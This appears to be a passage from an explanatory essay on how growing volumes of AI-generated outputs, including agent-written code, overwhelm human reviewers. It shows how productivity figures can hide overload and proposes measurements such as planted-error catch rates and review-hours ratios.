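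Exempting some outputs from review is a more open way to cut the load, but a single exemption doesn't help for long. If a fully occupied team's capacity stays fixed while volume grows by 30% a year, it can properly review only 77% of outputs after one year, 27% after five and 7% after ten. Managers therefore have to widen the exemptions every year. This can be sensible if they exempt the safest outputs first. It is more dangerous if they exempt whatever annoys reviewers most, since the outputs slowest to check may also be the most likely to contain faults.

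By June 2026, many Claude Code users had exempted some commands from approval. This observation covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether they did so because prompts had become more frequent.

### Code that agents write

A software team can run into the same problem even though it controls its own intake. Suppose eight programmers each finish two code changes a day, and a colleague needs half an hour to review each one. The team spends eight hours a day on review, or one hour per programmer. If coding agents then let each programmer produce ten changes a day, review takes 40 hours a day, or five hours per programmer. If the programmers still spend only one hour a day on it, each change gets six minutes of review.

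The number of changes can understate the review load. If the agents' changes are also twice the length and take twice as long to review, the team needs 80 hours of review a day, but eight people working eight hours each have only 64. Managers who measure the team by completed changes would still see a fivefold improvement as long as everyone approved quickly.

Automated tests can do some of this work, and Naito's model excludes any output that a program can verify as correct. But most tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass them all and still be wrong, as in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The model therefore applies to code review when the question is, for example, whether a change does what the customer wanted, but not when it is whether the program still runs.

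Unlike a patent office, the team can start fewer tasks. It could adopt something like arXiv's limit and let each programmer have at most three changes waiting for review, so no more than 24 would be waiting at once. If the team properly reviews 16 a day, Little's law gives an average wait of no more than a day and a half. The agents would often be idle, but more unfinished changes would only make the queue longer. The team would also need to limit the size of each change, or programmers could get around the rule by combining several into one.

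### Why the figures look healthy

Suppose the reviewers in the example work 500 hours in total, whether they have 10,000 outputs to review or 100,000. At the higher volume, their time per output falls from three minutes to 18 seconds. Suppose also that the hurried reviewers reject only 1% of sound outputs instead of 5%, since they look for fewer problems. The table shows the figures their manager might track, followed by the most important figure.

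| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed per hour | 20 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 94% | 99% |
| Faults caught | 60 | 100 |
| Faulty share of released outputs | 0.42% | 0.40% |
| Faulty outputs released | 40 | 400 |

Almost everything seems to have improved. The team is ten times as productive, has no backlog, rejects less good work and catches more faults. Complaints per 1,000 outputs would hardly change, because the faulty share of what people receive is nearly the same. Total complaints would rise tenfold, but so would output, so the manager may attribute the rise to growth.

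The manager can't count the 400 faults directly because reviewers record only the faults they notice. Naito likewise distinguishes between the errors an institution observes, which it can learn from, and the ones it misses. The institution may discover some missed faults later, when a customer complains or a court cancels a patent, but it never discovers others. For example, a patient who receives a plausible but incomplete answer may have no reason to complain.

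The approval rate doesn't settle the matter either, since a more reliable model would also raise it.

### Measurements that would reveal the problem

An operator can detect overload by collecting figures that don't depend on reviewers noticing faults.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review hours needed, divided by hours available | Above one | Needs a realistic estimate of how long a proper check takes |
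| Time per item compared with its length | Long items take no longer than short ones | An item may be open on the screen while nobody reads it |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Falls over time or at busy hours | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Faults found in a second check of approved outputs | More per 1,000 than before | Needs a large sample when faults are rare |
| Share of outputs exempt from review | Rises without new evidence that they are safe | Some exemptions are justified |
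| Later corrections, refunds and successful appeals | More per 1,000 outputs | Arrive late and leave out faults that nobody notices |

An operator can spot a shortage of review time before any harm occurs by comparing the hours needed with the hours available. If a proper check takes three minutes, 100,000 outputs need 5,000 hours of review. A team with 500 hours can properly check only a tenth of them, whatever its approval rate. The operator should time a proper check under good conditions, because reviewers may already be rushing, which would lower the current average.

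Comparing review time with output length takes little work, since most review software already logs when a reviewer opens and approves each item. At four words a second, a 300-word reply takes 75 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it after ten seconds can't have read it all. One quick approval may be fine, for example if the reviewer had seen the same text before. But if 50-word and 500-word outputs both take 20 seconds on average, reviewers are probably skimming the long ones.

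An operator can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors for reviewers to find. About 50 planted errors a month are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 20%, because chance would usually move either result by less than 14 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 in each period. The operator should spread the planted errors over the day, since an average can hide that reviewers become careless by late afternoon.

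A second check of approved outputs finds faults that the first missed, but it takes far more work. If 0.4% of approved outputs are faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain only about one faulty output. The second reviewer also needs more time than the first had, or they may miss the same faults.

Naito suggests comparing these error measures with each day's workload and setting a limit below the point where errors begin to rise. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors at 20 items an hour, 58% at 30 and 40% at 50. An operator might set the limit at 30 an hour and carry unfinished work over to the next day. Managers could then see any overload as a backlog and respond to it.
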